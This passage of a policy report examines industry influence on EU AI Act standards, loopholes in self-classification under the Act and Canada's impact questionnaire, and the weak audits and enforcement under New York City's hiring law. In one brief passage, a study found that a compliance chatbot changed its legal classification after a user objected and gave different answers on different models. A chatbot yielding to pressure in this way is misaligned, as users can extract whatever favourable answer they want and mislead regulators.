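This is the best public count, but it is poor. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives over 1,000, including national bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who lists the committee on a profile, but consultants have more reason than most to list it because they sell their expertise.

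The European Commission's figures also conflict. In January 2025, it told the campaigners that industry still made up the majority of the experts. A year later, it cited an internal questionnaire in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In that questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission holds no official statistics. The categories may explain part of the difference, since an "independent" could be a consultant with undisclosed clients.

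Having a seat does not guarantee influence. National delegations vote on the drafts, but the EU-funded groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment cannot. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch national committees, and that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations. An official on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. Another expert heard people from seven countries give much the same opinion, then realised that "they all have the same line manager".

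Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the standards work, said that companies offer their internal policies as a first draft because a standard close to current practice is easy to meet. This kind of capture overlaps with Edelman's account of employers supplying the content of employment law. Shrishak also warned that a company could "tick all the boxes" of a standard on biased data and still do harm.

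The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard, is better evidence about industry capture than any headcount. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard and was also the editor for the European item. The standard covers risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. The expert feared that companies could trade those rights off against profit. JTC 21 declined to adopt the standard wholesale and went through it line by line, and the Commission separately found it unsuitable for the Act.

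So the industry acted with intent but lost on this point, which makes this a case of influence rather than capture. The dispute delayed the quality management standard by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that companies wanted delay. Late standards also contributed to the postponement of the high-risk duties. Companies that dislike those duties gained from the postponement, but inferring that they planned it because they gained would repeat Stigler's mistake.

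The Commission had also not accepted any standard for the AI Act when it replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026, so there was no finished standard to test for capture. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry that November without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the reply from the European Commission (2026). The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) nevertheless asked for more openness, which outsiders would need to trace a clause to the company that proposed it.

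### The code for general-purpose AI

Companies that make general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by following a separate, voluntary code of practice. Independent chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. But model providers had workshops with the chairs that other participants did not attend. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl later concluded that large technology companies had lobbied to weaken the code and had "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

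Access of this kind is worth having, but the case for capture depends on what changed in the text. The first draft, in November 2024, named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final code of July 2025 names four risks that providers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination now falls under a broad heading of risks to fundamental rights, where providers have to identify specific risks themselves. A company might well prefer that, but the chairs might also have decided that discrimination depends more on how customers use a model than on the model itself. Without evidence linking the change to a company's request, we know only that companies had privileged access and that the code changed in a way some people reasonably dislike. Meta refused to sign even the final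 version, which counts against the idea that the industry simply wrote its own code, though Meta may only have wanted an even weaker one.

### The case for industry's involvement

Somebody has to turn "appropriate data governance" into a test that an engineer can run, and many of the people who know how are employed by AI companies. The Commission rejected a proposal to apply its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to JTC 21 because the rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. A standard written without such people could easily demand measurements that nobody can make, which would also lead to box-ticking.

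The process also has some counterweights. An association of small businesses convenes the group drafting the standards on risk and quality management. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, and about a dozen officials reviewed every draft in February 2025. The EU gives the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year to take part in standard-setting in every field, not just AI. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that a lack of resources and awareness limits participation by civil society and academics.

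Companies also differ in what they want. White and Larsson (2025), who study AI standards at Lund University, describe standards as the product of conflict and compromise between interests. In Stigler's theory, established firms often want more regulation because it hurts their competitors. If an assessment costs every vendor $100,000, that is $100 per customer for a vendor with 1,000 customers and $20,000 per customer for a start-up with five. A large vendor could therefore be content with a long, expensive checklist that poses no threat to its business.

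There is little sign so far that companies have sought algorithmic rules to keep out competitors. Vendors in New York asked for a narrower law, and the big technology companies in Europe wanted lighter standards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) maintains that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could also try to influence an AI regulator for their own benefit. But a company's preferences can change once it has paid to comply. Carpenter and Moss describe how the largest American textile manufacturers stopped asking for changes to a cotton-dust rule after they had met it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they had come to value the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive through inertia or because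 the public supports it.

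## Can an organisation steer a flowchart to the answer it wants?

A company that fails to narrow a rule while officials are writing it can still try to answer the rule's questions narrowly afterwards, because it classifies its own system. Canadian and European officials have closed the crudest loopholes, but several remain, and nobody has measured how often organisations use them.

Moving to a lighter tier isn't always an abuse. A vendor might remove the ranking function from a hiring tool so that the strict rules no longer apply. The rules have then achieved something, because applicants no longer face the ranking, but they achieve nothing if the vendor keeps the function and only describes it differently.

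### Ways out of a branching rule

The easiest way for an organisation to steer a flowchart is to describe its system narrowly. From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used software that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, according to *When Is a Decision Automated?* Officers looked harder at applicants with higher ratings. When two campaign organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". That may have been literally true, but an officer who looks harder at an application will probably find more reasons to refuse it. In August 2020, before a court could hear the case, the Home Office promised to stop using the tool.

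The same argument would fail in Canada, where the federal government's scope guide covers software that scores or classifies a client, or triages applications by machine-defined criteria, even if an officer makes the final decision.

Where a rule covers only decisions that software makes alone, an organisation can also avoid it by adding a person who decides in name only. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, for example, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a tool that scores 500 CVs overnight and a manager who glances at the shortlist of ten and invites them all to interview. The company can point to a human decision-maker, but that person did not consider the other 490 applicants.

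*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes a warning from European data protection authorities that an organisation can't escape the rules by "fabricating human involvement". In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), accepts a recruiter's involvement as meaningful if the recruiter weighs the scores alongside CVs and other evidence for every candidate, not just the high scorers. But the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. It is also hard to police, since a log can show that somebody clicked "approve" but not whether they thought about it. New York's hiring law has a similar weakness, because employers judge for themselves how much weight a tool carries.

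Some organisations may prefer to relabel their role. The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the provider, so a firm that adapts a general-purpose model for hiring has a reason to call itself only a deployer. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, as summarised in the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a firm may become the provider if it gives a model a new, high-risk purpose or puts its own brand on a high-risk system. Developers of general-purpose systems might also try to avoid the high-risk tier by banning high-risk uses in their terms of service while their marketing makes those uses look easy. The draft guidelines treat a blanket ban as insufficient unless all the other materials consistently exclude the same uses.

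An organisation can also steer the answer more subtly by splitting a project into parts. A vendor could present a hiring system as a CV reader, a scoring module and a scheduling assistant, and argue that most of the parts are only clerical. The draft guidelines treat agentic AI (systems that carry out a chain of steps with little supervision) as a whole, so a system isn't exempt just because its parts are. Canada's guide similarly covers software that makes one decision in a series leading to the final one. Neither approach helps much if the parts come from separate vendors and nobody looks at the combination.

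### Article 6, step by step

For the provider of a hiring tool, the tests in Article 6 run roughly as follows:

1. EU product law normally requires no outside safety check for a hiring tool, so the provider continues.
2. Recruitment appears in Annex III, so the provider has to continue. A tool with no listed use would drop out here.
3. If the tool profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things such as their performance at work, it is high-risk.
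4. If it doesn't profile anyone, poses no significant risk and meets one of the four conditions in Article 6(3), the provider may exempt it, but must register it before putting it on the market.

The four conditions are that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions but doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review, or prepares for an assessment listed in Annex III.

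Software that ranks applicants should stop at the third step, while software that converts CVs into a common format can probably use the exemption. Tools between these two are harder to classify. One that "highlights relevant experience" may be tidying up a document or evaluating a person, and the answer depends on a description that the provider writes. The draft guidelines say the exemption is narrow, but they are not final.

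The provider's stated purpose also matters at the first step. The European Union's 2026 regulation changed the definition of a safety component, so that a component has a "safety function" only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce a risk to people or property. The preamble excludes features that serve only convenience or performance optimisation. However, a component also counts if its failure would endanger people. As Paul, Weiss explain, calling something a "performance optimiser" won't exclude it if it could realistically fail in a way that creates a physical hazard.

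Registration is the main public check on the exemption. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing it for exempt systems, but Parliament and the member states kept it after objections from EU data protection bodies. They did shorten the entry, so providers no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where the system is available. The public will be able to see which condition a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks its system meets it.

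National authorities can reclassify a system that a provider has wrongly treated as exempt, as *EU Database Registration Requirements* notes, but they first need a reason to investigate. A larger gap is that only providers that reach the fourth step have to register an exempt system. A provider that decides at the second step that its product has nothing to do with recruitment files nothing, so authorities will find this bolder self-classification harder to detect than a claimed exemption.

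### When software fills in the flowchart

Many small companies have no lawyer to work through Article 6, and free online "compliance checkers" are meant to do this for them. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 of these tools, chosen from 45 for popularity, public access and use of the Act's final text. Eight were questionnaires (including one from the European Commission), two were chatbots, and two analysed technical documents or test results. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

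The researchers invented six systems, one for each main branch of the Act: emotion recognition at work (prohibited), CV screening (high-risk), a shop's chatbot (transparency duties), a general-purpose model, a spam filter (minimal risk) and a model used only for research (out of scope). They entered all six into each of the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. For each of the 12 tools, they also checked which of 18 articles of the Act it covered.

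| Part of the AI Act | Tools that covered it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 10 |
| High-risk classification (Article 6) | 10 |
| Each of the main lifecycle duties, such as risk management, data governance and human oversight (Articles 9–15) | 4 or 5 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | 3 |
| Registration (Article 49) | 3 |

None of the six questionnaires that branch according to the user's answers covered the lifecycle duties in Articles 9 to 15. Tao and colleagues suggest that a few questions can sort a system into a category but can't establish whether a company manages its data properly. The tools are only meant to classify systems, so this is a mild criticism, but a user who gets a risk label may easily think no further work is needed.

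The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13% to 23% in the collections of mostly scientific text used for comparison. The average for each tool ranged from 34% to 92%, and the Commission's own tool averaged 83%. Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 (76%) gave no instruction that a user could carry out. Most of those did state a legal duty, though, and when the researchers counted such statements as useful, the share of unhelpful sentences fell to 15%.

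An organisation that wants a particular answer may be able to get it, because none of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One tool gave a "prohibited" result to anyone who selected "real-time biometric identification", although the Act's ban concerns law enforcement in public places. A private company with a lawful system had to give a false answer, "none of the practices mentioned", to continue.

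One of the chatbots first classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right to object, but the chatbot may also change its answer after a bad objection, and the user could then save only the favourable reply. In another test, the same chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when it ran on the older model GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. A user could therefore also try different models to get the answer they wanted.

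The study does not show that anybody does this. The researchers entered the answers themselves and discuss strategic use only as a threat. They did not establish a definitive legal answer for every output, so the study has no overall error rate. They collected one report for each combination of tool and system, and they didn't measure how closely their two annotators agreed before discussing disputed cases. The hedge count also doesn't distinguish evasive wording from proper caution, and "may" is often the right word when a tool lacks some of the facts. The researchers chose the tools in September 2025, before lawmakers amended the Act, and some of the tools have probably changed since.

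### How a Canadian project can drop a level

Canada's scored questionnaire replaces most of these legal judgments with arithmetic. The risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points, and the mitigation questions carry up to 77. The score as a percentage of the maximum determines the impact level. Under the current ranges, level I is up to 25%, level II is 26% to 50%, level III is 51% to 75%, and level IV is 76% or more. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its raw score.

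Suppose a department wants software to assess benefit applications, and its answers add up to 91 risk points and 62 mitigation points.

- The raw score is 91 / 169, or 54%, which is level III.
- The mitigation score is 62 / 77, or 80.5%, so the deduction applies.
- The reduced score is 91 × 0.85 = 77.35, and 77.35 / 169 is 46%, which is level II.

The table compares the duties at the two levels, using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text of the directive. The rows on peer review and outages follow the Secretariat's newer *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

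| Duty | Level III | Level II |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | A human must make it | Software may make it alone |
| Approval before launch | The department's deputy head, its top civil servant | No special approval |
| Staff training | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation only |
| Public notice | Notice, plus published documentation about the system | Notice only |
| Contingency plans for outages | Required | Not required |
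| Peer review | At least one expert | At least one expert |

The deduction matters most to an applicant when it removes the requirement that a human make the final decision, which it can do for raw scores from 51% to about 58%. For raw scores from 76% to about 88%, the deduction moves a project from level IV to level III, which doesn't require approval from the Treasury Board itself.

This can be a fair reward, because earning 62 of 77 points takes many safeguards, such as bias checks, audit trails and a proper way to appeal, and some departments might not build them without a reward. The resulting system may well be safer than one with few safeguards and a tired official who approves everything. A department that did this work to reach level II has achieved substantive compliance, even if its motive was to avoid needing the deputy head's approval.

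The reward is harder to defend when the safeguards have little to do with the duties they replace. Removing names from a dataset protects privacy, but it doesn't help an applicant whose unusual circumstances only a human would notice. Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 points, so a department could consult nobody and still qualify with the other 67. The deduction also comes all at once. With 61 mitigation points, the department in the example would get no deduction and stay at level III. One more point would take 13.65 points off its impact score, so whoever judges whether a half-finished safeguard counts has a strong reason to say yes.

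A department can also reach level II without any safeguards. Under the official instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer should select the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, since an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but it rewards ignorance on risk questions, because a risk nobody has investigated scores as low as one the department has ruled out. In the example, losing seven risk points would bring the raw score down to 84 / 169, or just under 50%. The 16 questions about data carry up to 55 points in total, so two or three unknown answers might be enough to lose seven.

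Peer review is the main defence. The reviewer has to check the answers against the documents and confirm the impact level before going further. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's checklist for reviewers includes a question about whether any discrepancies point to a different level. This is a better check than anything in the European scheme, where nobody has to examine a provider's reasoning before launch. But the department selects the reviewer and may pay them, which the guide lists as a possible conflict of interest.

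Peer review also starts only at level II, so a department that understates its risks enough to reach level I avoids the reviewer who would have noticed. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one tool that helps staff manage claims show a raw score of 30, which put the project at level I, with no peer review and no duty to notify applicants. The score may be accurate, but the rules did not require an independent expert to confirm it.

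### What companies did to stay below $75 million

Researchers have measured this kind of avoidance in American company law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, requires listed companies to report on their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor examine them. From late 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, applied these requirements to companies with at least $75 million in public float, the market value of shares not held by executives and other insiders. Smaller companies had their deadline repeatedly postponed, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the outside audit.

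Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared companies that had a reason to stay below the exemption threshold with a control group that did not. The companies below the threshold invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings. Each of these tends to hold down a company's public float, and it is hard to think of another reason for a company to publicise its bad news.

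Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, measured the cost of compliance by comparing companies just above the $75 million threshold with companies just below it. This comparison is reliable only if chance decides which side a company is on, and Iliev found signs that some companies had managed their float to stay below. He therefore used companies' float from 2002, before the requirement depended on it. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies, which explains why some tried to avoid it.

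These companies changed their investment and their share ownership, both of which cost money. Changing an answer on a questionnaire costs almost nothing, so if the duties are equally unwelcome, we should expect more avoidance when a scored form determines them. But a Canadian department has no shareholders and may find level III less of a burden than a small company finds an audit. The American studies also cover only companies near the threshold during a few years, so we can't use them to estimate what share of organisations in another field would behave this way.

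Legislators keep using sharp thresholds because they are easier to apply than vague standards. A company can find out in minutes whether its float exceeds $75 million, and a regulator can check the figure without an argument. A vague standard such as "significant risk" has no exact line to stay below, but it favours organisations with good lawyers, and officials may apply it differently to similar cases. Exempting small firms also spares them compliance costs that could exceed the public benefit.

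Better design can reduce the avoidance. In 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission decided that a company that had crossed $75 million would have to fall below $50 million to escape again, so dropping just below $75 million no longer helped. Canada could spread its 15% deduction over a range of mitigation scores, so that no single answer was worth 13 points. It could also count unknown risks as high.

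A sharp threshold also makes avoidance visible, because an unusual number of cases will fall just on the favourable side. Canadian departments publish their final assessments, so a researcher could look for raw scores crowded just below 51% and mitigation scores crowded just above 80%. Crowding in the raw scores would be suspicious, but in the mitigation scores it could be innocent, since a department that honestly added safeguards until it qualified would also score just above 80%, like one that exaggerated. Somebody would have to check whether the safeguards exist to tell the two apart.

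## What did New York City's hiring-audit law produce?

Several teams have collected the bias audits published under New York's Local Law 144 and looked for signs of avoidance. They found few audits, and those give little evidence of whether the tools are fair. State auditors later concluded that the city had enforced the law badly in its first two years. Some employers say they stopped using automated tools in the city because of the law, but no study shows whether discrimination in hiring fell or rose.

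### What an employer has to do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies, under the city's rules, only when an employer relies on a hiring tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The employer must commission the yearly bias audit and post the summary on its careers page, with the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

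The notice must also explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available. But the rules don't require employers to offer one, so a candidate who doesn't want software to score them may have to apply elsewhere.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that ignored the audit requirement for a year could in theory owe about $550,000.

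### How the impact ratio works

The impact ratio is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the city's sample audit, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

Many tools score applicants and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The city gives the example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Women have a ratio of 0.82 compared with men, but Asian women have a ratio of only 0.33 compared with Hispanic men, because 25% of Asian women and 75% of Hispanic men score above the median. These two groups contain only 12 and 16 people, so chance could explain much of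 the gap. Even if it didn't, the employer could publish the 0.33 and keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum ratio.

Comparing scores at the median can also miss a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1.0, meaning equal rates. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the rate that men do, but the published audit would not show this difference.

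American employers usually judge these ratios by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The rule isn't the legal definition of discrimination, and Local Law 144 doesn't mention it. But employers know that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published ratio of 0.6 against them.

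### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, about four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates as if they were applying for jobs (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

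The documents were also hard to find. Students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages, and only 31% of the documents they identified as bias audits actually were. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants. The sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and practice may differ in warehouses and restaurants, for example.

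It is tempting to read these numbers as mass disobedience, but Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside the company can tell. An employer with no audit on its website may have:

- no automated hiring tool
- a tool, but no knowledge of the law
- a tool that it has decided the law doesn't cover
- a tool that it is still trying to find an auditor for
- an audit that it has chosen not to publish
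- notices that it sends by email or post
- documents posted somewhere that nobody thought to look

Researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where a missing document doesn't show whether an employer broke the law. Each employer decides whether the law covers it based on how much weight it gives a tool's score, which only the employer knows. Researchers can therefore count the employers that complied, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

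Most of the employers in the study didn't reply to the research team's questions. Of the 26 that did, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but an employer hiding a bad audit would probably give the same answer.

The city keeps no public register of audits, so the number found depends on how thoroughly someone searches. In a pilot search, Wright and colleagues found reports from 14 employers within a month of the law taking effect. A month later, Fleischer-Black could find results from only five companies for *NYC AI Audit Law*, a report for the legal trade press.

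### What the audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, the largest collection of reports, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching between July 2023 and November 2024. They found 44 reports posted by 31 organisations, some of them vendors. These contained 116 separate audits, since a report can cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report. More than 98% of those companies reportedly use applicant-tracking software, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap is suggestive at best.

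Under the law, auditors should normally use records of the tool's real decisions, and 75% of the reports did. Another 16% relied on test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind of data the remaining 9% used. Some of the test data could not have revealed any bias. At least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, which have nothing to do with how the tool scores people. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

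Even when an audit uses real records, an employer may rely on data pooled from several of the vendor's customers. If it has already used the tool, it must contribute its own records, but readers usually can't tell how much of the data came from that employer. Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington share many identical figures, and Gerchick and colleagues think they probably draw on the same analyses. JetBlue's figures may therefore partly reflect people who applied to Citizens, a bank. Employers also set different cut-off scores, which makes pooled figures even less informative about any one of them.

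Auditors didn't always follow the formula. It divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so no ratio should be above 1, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one that was. This happened mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could be the comparison group.

The two studies' percentages for unfavourable results are not directly comparable, because their samples and units differ. Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 ratios, or about 2%, were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. A single audit can report about twenty ratios, and one low ratio is enough to count it in the 53%. Wright and colleagues' study covered just 13 distinct reports, so its nine low ratios could also have been spread over more than half of the reports.

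All the low ratios in the larger study involved race, alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results that contained a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The remaining cases showed no clear pattern. An audit that compares many small groups can be expected to produce some low ratios by chance, which is partly why the rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that 20% of ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The employer must still publish an excluded group's size and selection rate, so a determined reader could work out the ratio.

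### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Applicants often decline to state their sex or race. The auditor then leaves them out of the calculation and reports only how many there were. This information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and in several audits far more applicants were left out than included.

Leaving people out can greatly change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men, 42 of 100 women, and 10 of 40 applicants whose sex was not recorded. The published ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. The table shows what the ratio would be if we knew the sex of the other 40.

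| The 40 unrecorded applicants | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 42 of 100 (42%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.84 |
| All women | 52 of 140 (37%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.74 |
| All men | 42 of 100 (42%) | 60 of 140 (43%) | 0.98 |
| The 10 selected were men, the 30 rejected were women | 42 of 130 (32%) | 60 of 110 (55%) | 0.59 |

The same published figure is therefore compatible with near-equality and with a large disparity.

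Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for the real audits, but with less data, because the law doesn't require auditors to report how many of the unrecorded applicants the tool selected. For each group, they assumed that all the unrecorded applicants belonged to it, then calculated the ratio if the tool had rejected all of them and if it had selected all of them. In the example above, that would give a range of 0.60 to 1.17 for women.

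On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This shows how little the audits rule out, but it doesn't mean that 70% of the tools' results were biased. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unrecorded applicants are very unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range considerably by also publishing the selection rate of applicants whose sex or race they don't know.

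Companies still advertised their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

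### Two complaints in two years

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, chose to act mainly on complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department received only two complaints about automated hiring tools during that period, the news site Hoodline (2026) reported.

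Complaint-based enforcement depends on people knowing they have something to complain about, but a rejected applicant may not know that the employer used a tool. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's phone line for public services, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

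The department carried out one review of its own, covering 32 companies, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Some companies may have had more than one, and nobody has confirmed that all of them were actual violations. But a gap this large suggests that the department's reviewers didn't know what to look for. According to DLA Piper, the department used neither its formal enforcement workbook nor the technical experts available to it at another city agency.

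Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. The department therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply. It could not learn anything from this review about employers that had posted nothing, which is where null compliance is a problem.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, staff training, technical help with reviewing audits, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to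 fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found. This account comes from Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

The first part of the reply is weak because an agency that rarely looks for violations, and whose complaints line sends most callers elsewhere, will have no evidence of widespread non-compliance even if it exists. The point about resources is fairer, since proving that an employer relies mainly on a score could require going through its hiring records in detail. The extent of the department's powers is also unclear. Wright and colleagues state that the law does not let it investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely uses it.

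The department has since gained more money and staff, a new division for research and analytics, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, though a law firm has its own reasons to emphasise the risk. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. A separate bill would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement, according to Hoodline.

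### Why so little came of it

Four explanations for this record are plausible: the law covers few tools, nobody enforced it, publishing an audit is legally risky, and the audits are too limited to be useful. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The published documents are enough to show that the audits are thin, with random test scores, pooled records and missing applicants. The rules allow most of these weaknesses, so perfect compliance would not remove them. But their thinness doesn't explain why there are so few audits. If anything, an audit that reveals little should be easier to publish.

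The Comptroller's work also leaves little doubt that enforcement was weak until mid-2025, but it is unclear how much difference this made. If the law really doesn't cover most employers without an audit, a stricter department would find few violations.

Narrow scope and legal risk are the hardest explanations to separate, because an employer that is exempt and one that is hiding a bad result look the same from outside. The evidence for narrow scope includes the 23 employers that said the law didn't apply to them and the way lobbying and drafting choices shaped the law's definition. But several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. Narrow scope can't explain those cases, so legal risk must account for some of the missing audits, though nobody knows how many. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took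 down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, but it may have stopped using the tool.

Employers had a reason to withhold bad results. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 could publish it and provide evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, or stay silent and risk a fine from a department that received two complaints in two years. Still, more than half the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so many organisations did publish bad results. Either their lawyers were less worried, or the organisations thought that one low figure for a small group would do them little harm.

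An inspector could distinguish between these explanations by taking a random sample of employers that have posted nothing and examining how they use their tools. A surge of new audits after the department stepped up enforcement would also help, since exempt employers would have no reason to publish.

### Did discrimination change?

The law may have had its clearest effect on employers that have no audit to show because they avoided automated hiring tools. One company told Wright and colleagues that it complies by not using automated tools for jobs in New York, though it uses them elsewhere. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that some employers were avoiding the tools when the city had brought no enforcement actions. This is not box-ticking by the definition used here, because the employers changed how they hire.

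It is unclear whether the law makes applicants better off. If an employer drops a biased tool and goes back to recruiters who are more biased, discrimination rises. The law doesn't require anyone to publish an impact ratio for human recruiters, so a job seeker who finds a ratio of 0.85 for a tool can't tell whether a human would have been fairer. None of the reports that Wright and colleagues read explained the figures well enough for a job seeker to act on them.

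The audits can't show a trend, either. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Others used new data but gave no version number for the tool, so a better ratio could reflect a fairer tool, a different tool or a different set of applicants. Some employers replaced the previous audit with the new one at the same web address.

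A proper test of the law's effect on hiring would compare who was hired before and after July 2023 at New York employers, including those that never posted an audit, and at similar employers outside the city. No published study has done this. Researchers would need employers' hiring records, which the law doesn't require employers to share.

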